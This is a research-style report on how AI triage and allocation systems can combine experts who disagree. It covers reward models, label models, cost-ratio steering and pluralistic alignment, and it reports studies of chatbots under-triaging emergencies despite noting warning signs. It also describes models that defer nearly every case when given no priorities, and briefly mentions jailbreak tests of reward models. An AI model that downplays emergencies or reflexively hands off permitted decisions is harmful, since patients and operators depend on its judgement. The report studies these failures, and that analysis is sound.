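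They proved that the reward model then ranks options by their Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. The proof has two steps:

1. Training adjusts the scores until each option's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. If the prediction for David were too low, raising his score would improve the fit.
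2. A higher score raises an option's predicted win rate against every rival. The option with the higher observed win rate must therefore end up with the higher score.

An option's average win rate is its Borda count, rescaled. If a developer collects every medic's choice for every pair of casualties, David wins 70% of his comparisons (7 of a possible 10 points), Carla 60% and Erin 20%. The reward model's best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for David, 0 for Carla and −1.24 for Erin. With these scores, it would predict that 58% of medics prefer David to Carla, when only 40% do, and more data from the same medics would not correct this error.

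Siththaranjan and colleagues show that hidden context is harmless when it adds the same kind of random noise to every option, because the learned order then matches the order of average value. It causes problems when it matters much more for some options than for others. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If four fifths of users lose 1 unit of value from hearing about the grant and one fifth gain 10, mentioning it is worth 1.2 units per user on average, yet it loses 80% of the comparisons.

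Triage data could go wrong in the same way. A small group of medics might know that a certain sign means a patient will die within minutes, while most consider it slightly less urgent than a broken leg. Comparisons would count each medic's opinion as one vote, regardless of its strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average value from such comparisons, however many people make them. But they point out that a rule that gave more weight to strong preferences would favour whoever held the most extreme views.

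### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that hidden context may matter. The researchers tested this on a public data set in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, without telling the model which was which. The answers themselves explained 53% of the variation for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. The lower share for the combined data showed that the method had detected that the annotators were following different instructions.

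The researchers also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. One version of the new method did so 32.1% of the time when the researchers judged each answer by the middle of its range, but only 13.4% when they used the bottom. Using the bottom, its accuracy on ordinary questions was 66.2%, slightly below the standard model's 68.2%.

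Judging options by the low end of experts' ratings is another aggregation rule, since it lets a small group block an option it strongly dislikes. That seems reasonable for harmful answers. But in triage, if a few medics thought a green tag would be disastrous for a patient most considered well, the AI would avoid green, and over-triage would rise.

### What later work adds to the Borda result

Later work mostly accepts the proof but questions how closely real training matches its conditions. The proof lets every option have its own score, but real reward models calculate scores from shared features, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Ge and others that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one option above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The shared features cause this failure, because training looks for the best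 overall fit and can get a unanimous comparison wrong in order to fit many others. An option that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda count. *AllotNet* (2026), which models choices about humanitarian aid, is therefore wrong to blame the Borda count itself for sometimes ranking a "dominated" option highest, if "dominated" means that everyone prefers some other option.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result from Xiao and colleagues (2025). If only one person labels each comparison, RLHF follows the majority and ranks an option first if it beats every other. But the majority for each comparison is then one person's answer. If a single medic drawn at random compares Carla with David, there is a 40% chance that the label contradicts what most of the five medics think.

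Developers can also change the rule by changing the labels. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects reduce each comparison to its majority answer before training. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Carla beats both David and Erin by three votes to two, so she would come first whether or not the crew finds Erin. However, a 51% majority then counts as much as a unanimous one. *Differential Voting* (2026) designs training objectives that correspond to different voting rules, so the developer has to choose one openly.

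Duplicates are a particular problem for language models, which can produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options that closely resemble many others. This would reduce Erin's effect on David's score, but somebody has to define which casualties count as similar. For example, two people with burns may count as similar if the system compares injuries but not if it compares ages.

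In the cycle among X, Y and Z, any fixed winner is arbitrary. A maximal lottery chooses at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat it on average in a majority vote. Here it gives each casualty a one in three chance. A related training method, Nash learning from human feedback, searches for the same kind of solution across all of a model's answers. Comparisons don't reveal how strongly people feel, so a rule that relies on them can lose value. Halpern and colleagues report that when each annotator makes one comparison, a maximal lottery keeps the worst-case loss about as low as any rule can.

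But such a lottery doesn't protect minorities. If 60% of medics prefer Carla to David and there is no cycle, Carla always wins. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes giving groups influence in proportion to their size. Applied literally to one ambulance, this would mean giving Carla priority 60% of the time and David 40%. Ventilator rules already use lotteries to break ties, but few services would want to give two identical pairs of patients opposite priorities because their experts disagreed.

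Better questions can reduce the need for such compromises. A single comparison per person can't distinguish a group of medics who are all indifferent from one split between two strong views, since both produce a 50–50 vote. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that two comparisons per person can reveal the mix of views if preferences have a fairly simple structure. Developers can also record the context. *AllotNet* uses several sets of weights, and how much each set counts depends on the recorded circumstances. A triage version could take the number of ambulances as an input instead of averaging over the numbers medics imagined. So far, however, the researchers have validated *AllotNet* only on a simulated population whose preferences they set in advance.

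### When a model treats disagreement as error

Another approach assumes that each case has one correct label and tries to work out which raters are reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for medical records in which nobody knows a patient's true answer. A common version works as follows:

1. Take the majority label as a first guess at each patient's true category.
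2. Estimate each rater's errors from these guesses, for example how often they tag a truly red patient yellow.
3. Estimate the categories again, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the answers stop changing.

This works well when a true answer exists and raters make independent mistakes. If twelve people read a breathing rate from a blurred chart, the method can identify the careless readers and give their answers less weight. But it needs enough ratings. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* reports that the original method often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as if a rater never made a particular kind of mistake.

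The assumption fails when a minority consistently applies a different standard. Suppose most medics in a data set trained on START and a few on CareFlight. The START medics give a red tag to people who breathe fast, and the CareFlight medics give them a yellow tag if their other signs are good. The model will treat red as the correct tag and count the CareFlight medics' yellow tags as errors. Suppose it estimates that they tag 40% of truly red patients yellow, and that the START medics are right 95% of the time.

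Two START medics tag a new patient red, and three CareFlight medics tag her yellow. If red and yellow are equally common and the CareFlight medics tag 95% of truly yellow patients yellow, the odds of red are (0.95/0.05)² × (0.40/0.95)³, or about 27 to 1. The model gives a 96% probability that she is red, although most of the medics tagged her yellow. A simple majority vote would at least let the CareFlight medics decide the cases where they outnumber the others.

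Developers can look for signs that a disagreement is more than carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analysed online posts that annotators had labelled as hateful, merely offensive or neither. The annotators had also marked the words that led to their decision. Most pairs who chose different labels had marked largely the same words, and some had marked exactly the same ones, so they had evidently read the post but disagreed about which label it deserved. Models trained on the data still matched the majority label on about 70% of disputed posts. Medics could similarly mark the signs behind each triage tag. If two medics both mark fast breathing but choose different colours, neither has overlooked it, though they may disagree about what it predicts rather than about values.

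Some disagreement in triage is not worth preserving. In the German study of intensive care doctors, nearly half of the disagreement about survival also appeared when the same doctor judged a patient twice, and an AI has no reason to preserve that part. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how companies label data, therefore goes too far for triage when it rejects the assumption of a single truth and calls disagreement "a vital signal of real-world ambiguity". *NUTMEG* (2025) takes a middle course by estimating a separate true label for each group of annotators while removing individual mistakes within the group. For the fast-breathing patient, it could report red by START's standard and yellow by CareFlight's. The developer must know beforehand which groups matter, and must still choose between their answers.

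### Weighting moral views by credence

The rules so far combine people's judgements. A developer could instead combine moral views, weighting each by its credence, the degree of confidence that it is correct. The best-known method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, the developer multiplies each view's credence by the option's choiceworthiness according to that view, then adds up the results. The developer then picks the option with the highest total.

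Say one ventilator is free and two patients will die without it:

| | Chance of survival with ventilator | Years of life if they survive | Expected lives saved | Expected life-years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patient | 40% | 50 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Older patient | 60% | 15 | 0.6 | 9 |

The developer has 60% credence that triage should save the most lives and 40% that it should save the most life-years. Adding the raw numbers gives the younger patient 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.24 and the older patient 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 9 = 3.96, so the younger patient gets priority. If the second view instead measures life in units of 80 years, the same credences give totals of 0.34 and about 0.41, and the older patient gets priority. The result depends on how many life-years on the second view matter as much as one life on the first, which neither view specifies. The younger patient gets priority if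 that number is below about 37, and the older patient does if it is higher.

One remedy is to rescale the views so that each gives its best available option 1 and its worst 0. The older patient then wins by 0.6 to 0.4. But this makes the answer depend on who else is waiting. Suppose a child arrives with a 12% chance of survival and 75 years to live, which is an expected 9 life-years. The child comes last on lives saved and ties for last on life-years. Including the child in the rescaling narrows the gap between the first two patients on the lives view, and the totals become 0.75 for the younger patient and 0.60 for the older. As with the Borda count, adding a patient who had no chance of being chosen has changed the result.

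A very unlikely view can also determine the method's result. Suppose a developer has 0.1% credence in a view that treats taking a ventilator away from a patient as being as bad as a million deaths. Weighted by that credence, the objection counts as much as 1,000 deaths, which is enough to block almost any reassessment rule. Always following the most credible view avoids this problem, but it ignores the other views even when they imply that far more is at stake.

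A developer also has to assign a credence to each view. They could use the share of experts who hold it, but a view's popularity among experts is at best weak evidence that it is right. If the experts have only compared patients in pairs, the developer can't tell from their answers how much they think is at stake, which is the information this method needs most.

### How a committee wrote SALT

People who write protocols usually combine expert views by holding meetings, and rarely use a formula. According to FICEMS, a federally funded group of experts convened in 2006 to recommend one existing triage system as the US standard. Seven professional organisations chose the group's members. The members held conference calls and met twice in person, and at least two of them reviewed each of the nine protocols the group had found.

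Lerner and colleagues report that CareFlight had the best support in the literature. In one comparison of 1,144 trauma patients, it identified 82% of critical patients, compared with 85% for START, but its specificity was 96%, compared with START's 86%. However, nobody had tested it on the victims of a mass casualty incident. The committee decided that no existing protocol had enough evidence behind it and wrote a new one, SALT. Its members set out the features of the existing protocols in a grid, listed the key components and discussed each until they agreed. The published account records no votes, so it is unclear how much the members disagreed at the start.

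| Component | Existing practice | Committee's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by voice | A protocol called MASS asked casualties to walk or wave | Kept it, but moved people with obvious heavy bleeding into the first group |
| Casualties who can walk | Most protocols tagged them green | Examine them last before assigning a colour |
| Rescue breaths for a child | JumpSTART gave five | Reduced them to two, to match resuscitation guidelines and save time |
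| Colour for expectant | Some protocols used blue | Chose grey, because blue could also mean that a patient needed decontamination |

After adopting the wave command, the committee members realized in discussion that a casualty might wave and then bleed to death while waiting, so they changed the order. No voting formula can make that kind of correction, and a mechanical vote on each component could have combined parts that worked badly together. However, nobody had tested the new combination as a whole when the committee proposed it.

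The committee's text also left some disagreements for responders to resolve. Existing protocols set different limits for breathing rate. SALT replaces these limits with the question of whether the casualty is in respiratory distress, rather than averaging them or choosing one. Experts who favor different limits can all accept that wording, but responders then have to supply the limit themselves. This may partly explain why SALT had the lowest inter-rater agreement of the five protocols that Fisher and colleagues compared.

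SALT did not end the variation between protocols. Adopting it everywhere would have forced many agencies to change their practice considerably, so a larger group of 30 wrote the Model Uniform Core Criteria, which other protocols could also meet. Existing protocols already used 15 of the 24 criteria. In 2011 Lerner and colleagues wrote that procedures, tags and names still varied across the country. A national assessment that year, cited by FICEMS, found that 18 of 47 states had statewide disaster protocols and another 16 had only local ones. FICEMS's advisers said the cost of training was the main barrier to adopting the criteria.

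NHTSA, the US road safety agency, which also oversees ambulance policy, was still issuing teaching material on the criteria in 2018, according to its *New Guidelines for Teaching Mass Casualty Incident Triage Support Unified Emergency Response*. A 2021 literature search reported in *A translational triage research development tool* found 17 triage systems in use or under study worldwide, including SALT. Mehralian and colleagues have since created another by revising SALT.

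## Can an AI follow a stated trade-off or a chosen decision-maker?

Capable language models can follow a stated trade-off between missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals fairly closely. Researchers can also steer these models towards a particular medic's priorities, but have tested this on few real medics. Both approaches avoid blending the views of experts who disagree, because somebody chooses one objective or one person for the AI to match.

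### The Sacco method as a stated objective

Triage already has a protocol that begins with an explicit objective. Navin, Sacco and McGill (2009), in *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims*, describe the Sacco method, which they helped develop. It aims to maximise the expected number of survivors, given how many casualties the available vehicles can carry in each period. It has four steps:

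1. Score each casualty from 0 to 12, with up to 4 points each for breathing rate, pulse rate and response to a command or to pain.
2. Convert the score into a chance of survival, using a curve fitted to the records of Pennsylvania trauma patients.
3. Estimate how fast the score will fall if the casualty waits. For lack of good data, eleven trauma experts estimated the change over six hours, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and estimated again. The method uses the median.
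4. Find the order of transport that gives the most expected survivors.

The last step is a standard optimisation problem:

maximise the sum of V(s, t) × P(s, t) over all scores s and periods t

V(s, t) is the number of casualties with starting score s who leave in period t, and P(s, t) is each one's chance of surviving if they leave then. The number who leave in any period can't exceed the transport capacity. A computer solves the problem in seconds and can solve it again when another ambulance arrives.

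Suppose two people have crush injuries, and an ambulance has room for one of them. The next ambulance comes in 30 minutes, and either person would lose one point while waiting for it.

| | Chance of survival now | Chance after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 2 | 12.6% | 6.5% |
| Score of 6 | 71.9% | 55.5% |

START would tag the first person red and the second yellow, so the first person would go first, giving 0.68 expected survivors. The Sacco method would send the second person first, because waiting would lower that person's chance of survival more, and this order gives 0.78 expected survivors.

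In 18 simulations, the method increased the number of survivors by between 20% and 18-fold compared with START. An 18-fold gain is possible only if START saves at most one casualty in eighteen. The simulations presumably also used the survival and deterioration estimates that the method is designed to optimise for, which would have made START very unlikely to save more people.

An explicit objective makes disagreements easier to locate. How patients deteriorate is a factual question, so taking the median of the experts' estimates is reasonable, and better data could replace those estimates. The value judgement is in the objective, which counts only survivors and so gives no priority to a stable man who will lose his leg without prompt surgery. A planner who objects to this can see that the objective is the part to change.

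### ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies

Developers rarely give language models such an explicit objective. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that, among other things, advises people how soon to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 64 responses to clear emergencies, it recommended the emergency department only 31 times (48%) and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours the other 33 times.

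The 64 responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The service missed no textbook emergencies, such as stroke, in another 128 responses. OpenAI said the study did not reflect how people typically use the service, according to Pulse, a British publication for health professionals.

The service's explanations suggest that it sometimes had the relevant information but gave the wrong advice. In the asthma case, it described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then said the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure. Similar errors occurred less often in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), where chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies. They often noted severe deterioration but justified less urgent advice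 by pointing to the absence of a typical sign, such as active suicidal intent.

Yamin and colleagues used the ChatGPT Health cases to separate how well a model recognises emergencies from how it weighs the two kinds of error. They tested GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, along with newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The models' probabilities distinguished emergencies from other cases very well, with an AUC between 0.95 and 0.99. When the researchers included cases where physicians were unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department, the AUC was still 0.88 to 0.94.

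A service can rank patients well and still miss half the emergencies if its referral threshold is too high. ChatGPT Health referred only about 10% of non-emergencies, which suggests that it gave heavy weight to avoiding unnecessary visits.

### Recovering a model's cost ratio

Yamin and colleagues estimated each model's cost ratio from 1,248 versions of the cases. They fitted a curve relating the model's yes-or-no decisions about going to the emergency department to the probabilities it gave separately. The model's decision threshold t is the probability at which it is equally likely to answer yes or no, and its cost ratio is (1 − t)/t.

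For example, suppose a model refers almost everyone to whom it gives a probability above 30%, half of those at 25%, and almost nobody below 20%. Its cost ratio is 0.75/0.25, or 3.

This method compares a model's decisions with the model's own probabilities, so it doesn't require correct answers, and the ratio doesn't show whether those probabilities are accurate. A single ratio generally accounted for 80% to 100% of a model's decisions, so it is a good summary of how most of the models behave.

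When the researchers stated no priorities, the ratios reflected a moderate to strong preference for avoiding missed emergencies, varying between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. A hospital that switched to a cheaper model or setting could therefore change its triage policy without meaning to.

Asking a model for its cost ratio is less reliable than estimating the ratio from its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared the two methods using four somewhat older model configurations on diagnosis tasks. The ratios the models reported predicted 24% to 58% of their decisions correctly, while ratios estimated from the decisions predicted 61% to 82%.

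### Steering a model with a stated ratio

In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues also told the models in plain language how much worse one error was than the other. They used seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and estimated the ratio each model actually applied.

| Models | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Followed it closely, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 | Followed it closely over most of the range with reasoning, but changed little without it |
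| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction at every reasoning level, but by less than requested, especially at the extremes |

Stating the threshold instead of the ratio gave similar results. A developer who asks for a ratio of 10 therefore still has to check what ratio the model applies.

When given a stated ratio of 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini referred a roughly 50% larger share of clear emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. Lowering the referral threshold would normally add some unnecessary referrals, so the instruction probably also made the model's decisions more consistent with its probabilities.

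This fits the first of the study's two caveats, that a high threshold explains only part of the problem. At the same rate of unnecessary referrals, ChatGPT Health found fewer emergencies than could be found using GPT-5-mini's probabilities. The second caveat is that the researchers could not reproduce the service, because the tested version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions and safeguards.

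The answer format may explain some of the rest. Ramaswamy and colleagues required a choice among four lettered options. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recognised an asthma emergency in 0% to 24% of trials when they had to pick a letter, but in 100% when they could answer freely. Two Claude models showed no such gap. A cost ratio estimated from forced choices may therefore partly reflect the answer format.

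### Leaving the final choice to a fixed rule

A developer can also take the final choice away from the model. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital state its target ratio and review a modest sample of local cases. Software then finds the threshold that gives the lowest total of errors on those cases, weighted by that ratio, and applies it to the model's probabilities.

This corrects for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, as most of the models' were. With a cost ratio of 5, the threshold should be a true probability of about 17%. If 17% of the patients given a probability of 40% by a model turn out to be emergencies, the software would set the threshold at 40%. The correction works only while that relationship holds, so the hospital would have to repeat the review periodically.

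Noora Health, which answers medical questions from caregivers in India over WhatsApp, uses written rules instead of a threshold. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia et al., 2026) describes how a language model picks out symptoms from a list written by clinicians, and fixed rules then decide whether the combination is an emergency. A clinician who disagrees with a decision can find the rule behind it and propose a change. The system has triaged 152,421 queries and flagged 18.7% as emergencies. Its over-escalation rate was 17.8%, presumably as a share of the flagged queries, and missed emergencies did not increase. These figures depend on nurses noticing and reporting errors.

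### Matching a chosen medic

A cost ratio covers only one trade-off, and medics also disagree about others, such as whether to leave a current patient to search for more. DARPA's In the Moment programme tries to match a chosen person's priorities more broadly. DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) describes the aim as developing algorithms that people trust to make difficult decisions independently. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate such decisions.

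The programme's early work with language models used 62 invented triage scenarios. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* covers six attributes:

- protocol focus, or sticking to the rules (3 scenarios)
- fairness (6)
- risk aversion (8)
- continuing care for current patients (12)
- moral desert, or favouring patients who behaved well (12)
- utilitarianism, or doing the most good overall (21).

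To make a model act like someone with high fairness, for instance, the researchers described high and low fairness and asked for five answers under each description. An option gained support when the model picked it under the "high" description and lost support when the model picked it under the "low" one. The best model, Llama 2 13B, chose the right option 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones, compared with about 50% without instructions. Falcon 7B hardly improved.

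These models were small by current standards, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The more lasting limitation is that the scenario writers decided which option showed high fairness and intended the answer to be obvious. The test shows that a model can apply a description of a value, but not that it can predict what a particular medic would do.

Kitware, a contractor on the programme, later separated scoring the options from choosing one. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) have a language model score every option on each attribute from 0 to 1. A formula then picks the option whose scores are closest to the target profile. People can inspect the scores and change the target without rescoring the options. They test the method on everyday moral questions and chatbot answers, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the same approach for triage.

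Choosing the option closest to a medic's target can give odd results. Suppose the medic's target for saving the most lives is 0.7, and two options score 1.0 and 0.6. If the options are otherwise the same, the formula picks the second because it is closer to the target. But the medic's target may be 0.7 because other considerations sometimes outweigh the number of lives saved. That medic would be unlikely to prefer fewer survivors when nothing else is at stake. Adams and colleagues note that developers can replace the formula with one that weights attributes according to the context.

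### Do medics delegate to an AI like themselves?

McVay and colleagues tested whether alignment was linked to trust among the 64 military medical staff whose attributes they had measured. Each participant saw decisions by AI systems set to a profile like their own, systems set to a very different profile, and a baseline system with no target. The aligned systems matched their targets better than the baseline on all four attributes, and on combinations taken from real participants.

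People trusted an AI more when its decisions resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. The result for delegation was much stronger, as participants who had to choose between an aligned AI and the baseline chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

McVay and colleagues measured only a preference between two AI systems, so their result doesn't show that medics would delegate 85% of their decisions. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives the target for the programme's second phase as raising the preference for aligned systems over baseline ones from 60% to 85%, but Kitware elsewhere describes it as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI.

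Trust is also an incomplete test of whether an AI has the right target, because the programme measures the trust of the person who delegates, while the decisions affect patients. A medic who favours their own unit may trust an AI that does the same, but a more badly wounded soldier from another unit has good reason to object.

The second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity, where defenders have to balance keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running. It aims to let people delegate decisions without supervising each one. No one has tested whether medics would delegate real triage decisions this way.

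### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for an AI to respond to people with different values. Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. Steerable pluralism means adopting a particular perspective on request, for example by following a stated cost ratio or a medic's profile. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would.

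The woman from the earlier example breathes 34 times a minute but has a pulse and obeys commands. Suppose 60% of medics would tag her red and 40% yellow.

| Form | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Overton | Reports that red and yellow are both defensible, and why |
| Steerable | Tags her red if the service has chosen START, yellow if it has chosen CareFlight |
| Distributional | Tags her red with a probability of 60%, yellow with a probability of 40% |

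The Overton answer would help a committee writing a protocol or a doctor with an hour to decide, but not a crew with ten seconds and one tag. Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen range can make a weak view seem more credible than it is.

The distributional answer treats identical cases differently. If the AI tagged 100 women with the same signs, about 60 would be red and 40 yellow, and any two would have a 48% chance of getting different colours. No medic in the example thinks this is the right policy. The AI would also reproduce the inconsistency of individual medics. Sorensen and colleagues say this randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. The distributional answer would be more useful in a simulation, for example to help planners predict how a mixed group of responders would tag a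 crowd.

Randomness is easier to justify when patients compete for the same resource. If two patients have equally strong claims to one ventilator, a lottery gives each an equal chance of getting it. A fixed rule could also make the same kind of patient lose every time. This matters more if many hospitals use the same AI, because if one hospital turned a patient away, the next would too.

This argument supports a lottery between patients with equal or nearly equal claims, but not a random choice of which medic's standard to apply to a patient, particularly when there are enough ambulances for everyone. If experts disagree about whose claim is stronger, a lottery might still be a fair compromise, but the service should announce the odds beforehand so that patients can tell a deliberate lottery from an unreliable AI.

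### Handing over disputed cases

An AI could act alone only in cases where experts agree and refer the rest to a person. If a missed emergency can reasonably be judged 3 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the AI would refer only casualties with a 5% to 25% chance of an emergency.

Handing a case to a person carries an expected loss D, which includes the delay, the person's time and the chance that they get it wrong. If giving priority unnecessarily is a loss of 1, wrongly withholding it is a loss of R, and the case needs priority with probability p, then the expected loss is 1 − p from giving priority and pR from withholding it. Handing over is best when D is less than both, which means that p is between D/R and 1 − D.

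| Cost of handing over (D), with R = 10 | Hand over when p is between |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% and 70% |
| 0.8 | 8% and 20% |
| Above 0.91 | Never |

The models in the earlier study by Yamin and colleagues could defer instead of diagnosing. Some almost always deferred when they had no instructions about how bad each outcome would be, as if deferring did almost no harm. Giving them an explicit probability made them more decisive. A developer should therefore specify how bad deferral is, as well as how bad each of the two errors is.

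In a disaster, delay can do serious harm. Suppose an AI refers 10 of 40 casualties to a senior medic, who takes two minutes to decide each case. The average wait for a decision is 11 minutes. A casualty with a Sacco score of 6 that falls by one every half hour loses about half a percentage point of survival probability per minute, or about 6 percentage points over the average wait. If all ten were like this and got no help while they waited, the delay would add about 0.6 expected deaths. The medic's judgement would have to prevent more deaths than that to justify the wait. A committee allocating ventilators, by contrast, may have hours to decide.

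SALT's designers advised junior responders to use provisional red tags when in doubt. Such tags can reduce the harm, but they also use up ambulances, so they help less as ambulances become scarcer.

The AI also has to pick the right cases to hand over. *ELICITED* (2026) tested how well models triage patients through conversation. It examined severe under-triage, where a patient who belongs in one of the two most urgent levels of a five-level scale is put in one of the two least urgent. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they made these errors, but other models did not. For those other models, handing over low-confidence cases would miss the worst mistakes.

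Disagreement about values is a further problem, because a model can be certain of the facts in a disputed case. Handing the case to staff also makes the patient's priority depend on who is on duty, because staff disagree too. A service that wants consistent decisions would still have to give them a common rule.

### Who may choose the target?

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that developers state whose judgements define success. In triage, the main candidates are the medic, the patient, the hospital and a public body.

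The medic knows the scene and often bears responsibility for the decision. But if every medic sets their own target, a casualty's priority depends on whose AI reaches them first. Some attributes that In the Moment measures, such as favouring one's own unit, may describe medics accurately, but a health service could hardly defend them to the patients who lose out.

Patients have the strongest claim to decide matters that mainly affect them. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain might reasonably go to hospital at a 2% risk of an emergency, or wait at a 10% risk. Patients can't have the same authority over who gets the last ambulance, because each could set the target in their own favour.

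A hospital knows its staff, beds and usual patients, so it is well placed to supply the facts that a cost ratio depends on. It also has its own interests. Mohan and colleagues suspected that some hospitals discouraged transfers to protect their revenue.

*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) shows why an organisation's record can be a poor target. Weller and Barkett estimated how a court and a lender had weighed the facts of past cases, then told language models to use the same weights. Three models that had started far from the court's approach moved much closer to it. The models stayed far from the lender's approach, partly because they did not adopt its weights on protected characteristics such as sex and foreign-worker status. Weller and Barkett note that a closer match would not always be desirable, since the lender's past decisions may have been discriminatory.

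A public body can set one standard for a whole region, and voters and courts can hold it to account. But it is slower and further from the scene. In a workable division, the public body would set the goal and the permitted range of cost ratios, and hospitals would supply local facts and choose a ratio within that range. Medics could override the AI if they recorded a reason.

The argument for giving a public body the main role is that people who disagree about the right priorities may still accept a fair way of choosing them. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, call their influential version of this argument "accountability for reasonableness". It requires decision-makers to publish their rules and reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, allow appeals and revisions, and ensure that everyone follows these requirements. A casualty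 can't appeal in the middle of a disaster, so appeals in triage would have to be about the rule and be made before or after the event.

Critics object that the requirement of relevant reasons doesn't determine how to weigh lives against life-years, since fair-minded people can consider both relevant. If the organisers exclude one of these reasons, they make the value judgement that the procedure was supposed to settle. A fair procedure can also produce an unjust rule. Participants in a well-run public consultation might still favour denying ventilators to people with severe disabilities, so the law has to set some limits whatever the public prefers.

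Defenders can accept legal limits and still argue that someone has to choose within them, and that an open choice is easier to correct. On that view, it is better for a public service's AI to follow a stated trade-off than a chosen medic. The public can read and challenge a rule that treats a missed emergency as ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral. It would be much harder to explain to a patient why the AI copied one particular medic.

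## How should an AI's allocation choices be tested when experts disagree?

Testers should compare an AI's choices with the range of expert answers and with each objective that a service might reasonably adopt, because a single answer key mostly measures agreement with whoever wrote it. They can also look for faults that hardly any expert would defend, such as lowering a patient's priority because of an irrelevant detail. Tests should include disputed cases, since those are the choices where values matter most.

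### Agreement with one clinician

Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three language models 200 pairs of invented patients and asked which patient in each pair a primary care doctor should see first. He used his own choices as the answer key. Agreement with his choices, measured by kappa and averaged over three runs, was 0.17 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.23 for Gemini Advanced. On the pairs classed as hard, kappa was between 0.01 and 0.11.

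These models are long out of date, but the test still shows why one clinician's answers are hard to use as a standard. Kohane stressed that clinicians often disagree about such choices, and no second clinician judged the pairs, so we can't tell whether a colleague would have matched his answers better than the models did.

Each model's answers also changed from run to run, with a between-run kappa of −0.14 for GPT-4o, 0.09 for Claude and 0.26 for Gemini. Answers that vary this much can't closely match anyone's, so low agreement with Kohane doesn't show that a model's priorities differed from his.

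### The Alignment Compliance Index

Kohane also wanted to measure how well a model adapts to a given set of preferences, whoever holds them. He showed each model 100 of his decisions on other pairs, repeated the test and calculated an Alignment Compliance Index (ACI):

ACI = (C after − C before) + λ × (P after − P before)

C is the model's average agreement with the target, and P is the average agreement between its own runs. The weight λ sets how much this consistency counts. Kohane measured both kinds of agreement with kappa and set λ to 1.

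| | C before | C after | P before | P after | ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 | −0.14 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.16 | −0.37 |

GPT-4o's score is 0.09 for closer agreement plus 0.33 for greater consistency. The examples made the other two models worse on both counts.

Adding agreement and consistency together can hide a failure. When Kohane told the models to choose the patient who stood to gain more years of healthy life, GPT-4o's agreement with him fell from 0.17 to 0.09. But its three runs became identical, so its ACI was 1.07, the highest in the study. His choices were arguably the wrong target, because he had told the models to follow a different objective. Testers who use the index should report agreement and consistency separately, and check that the target matches the instructions.

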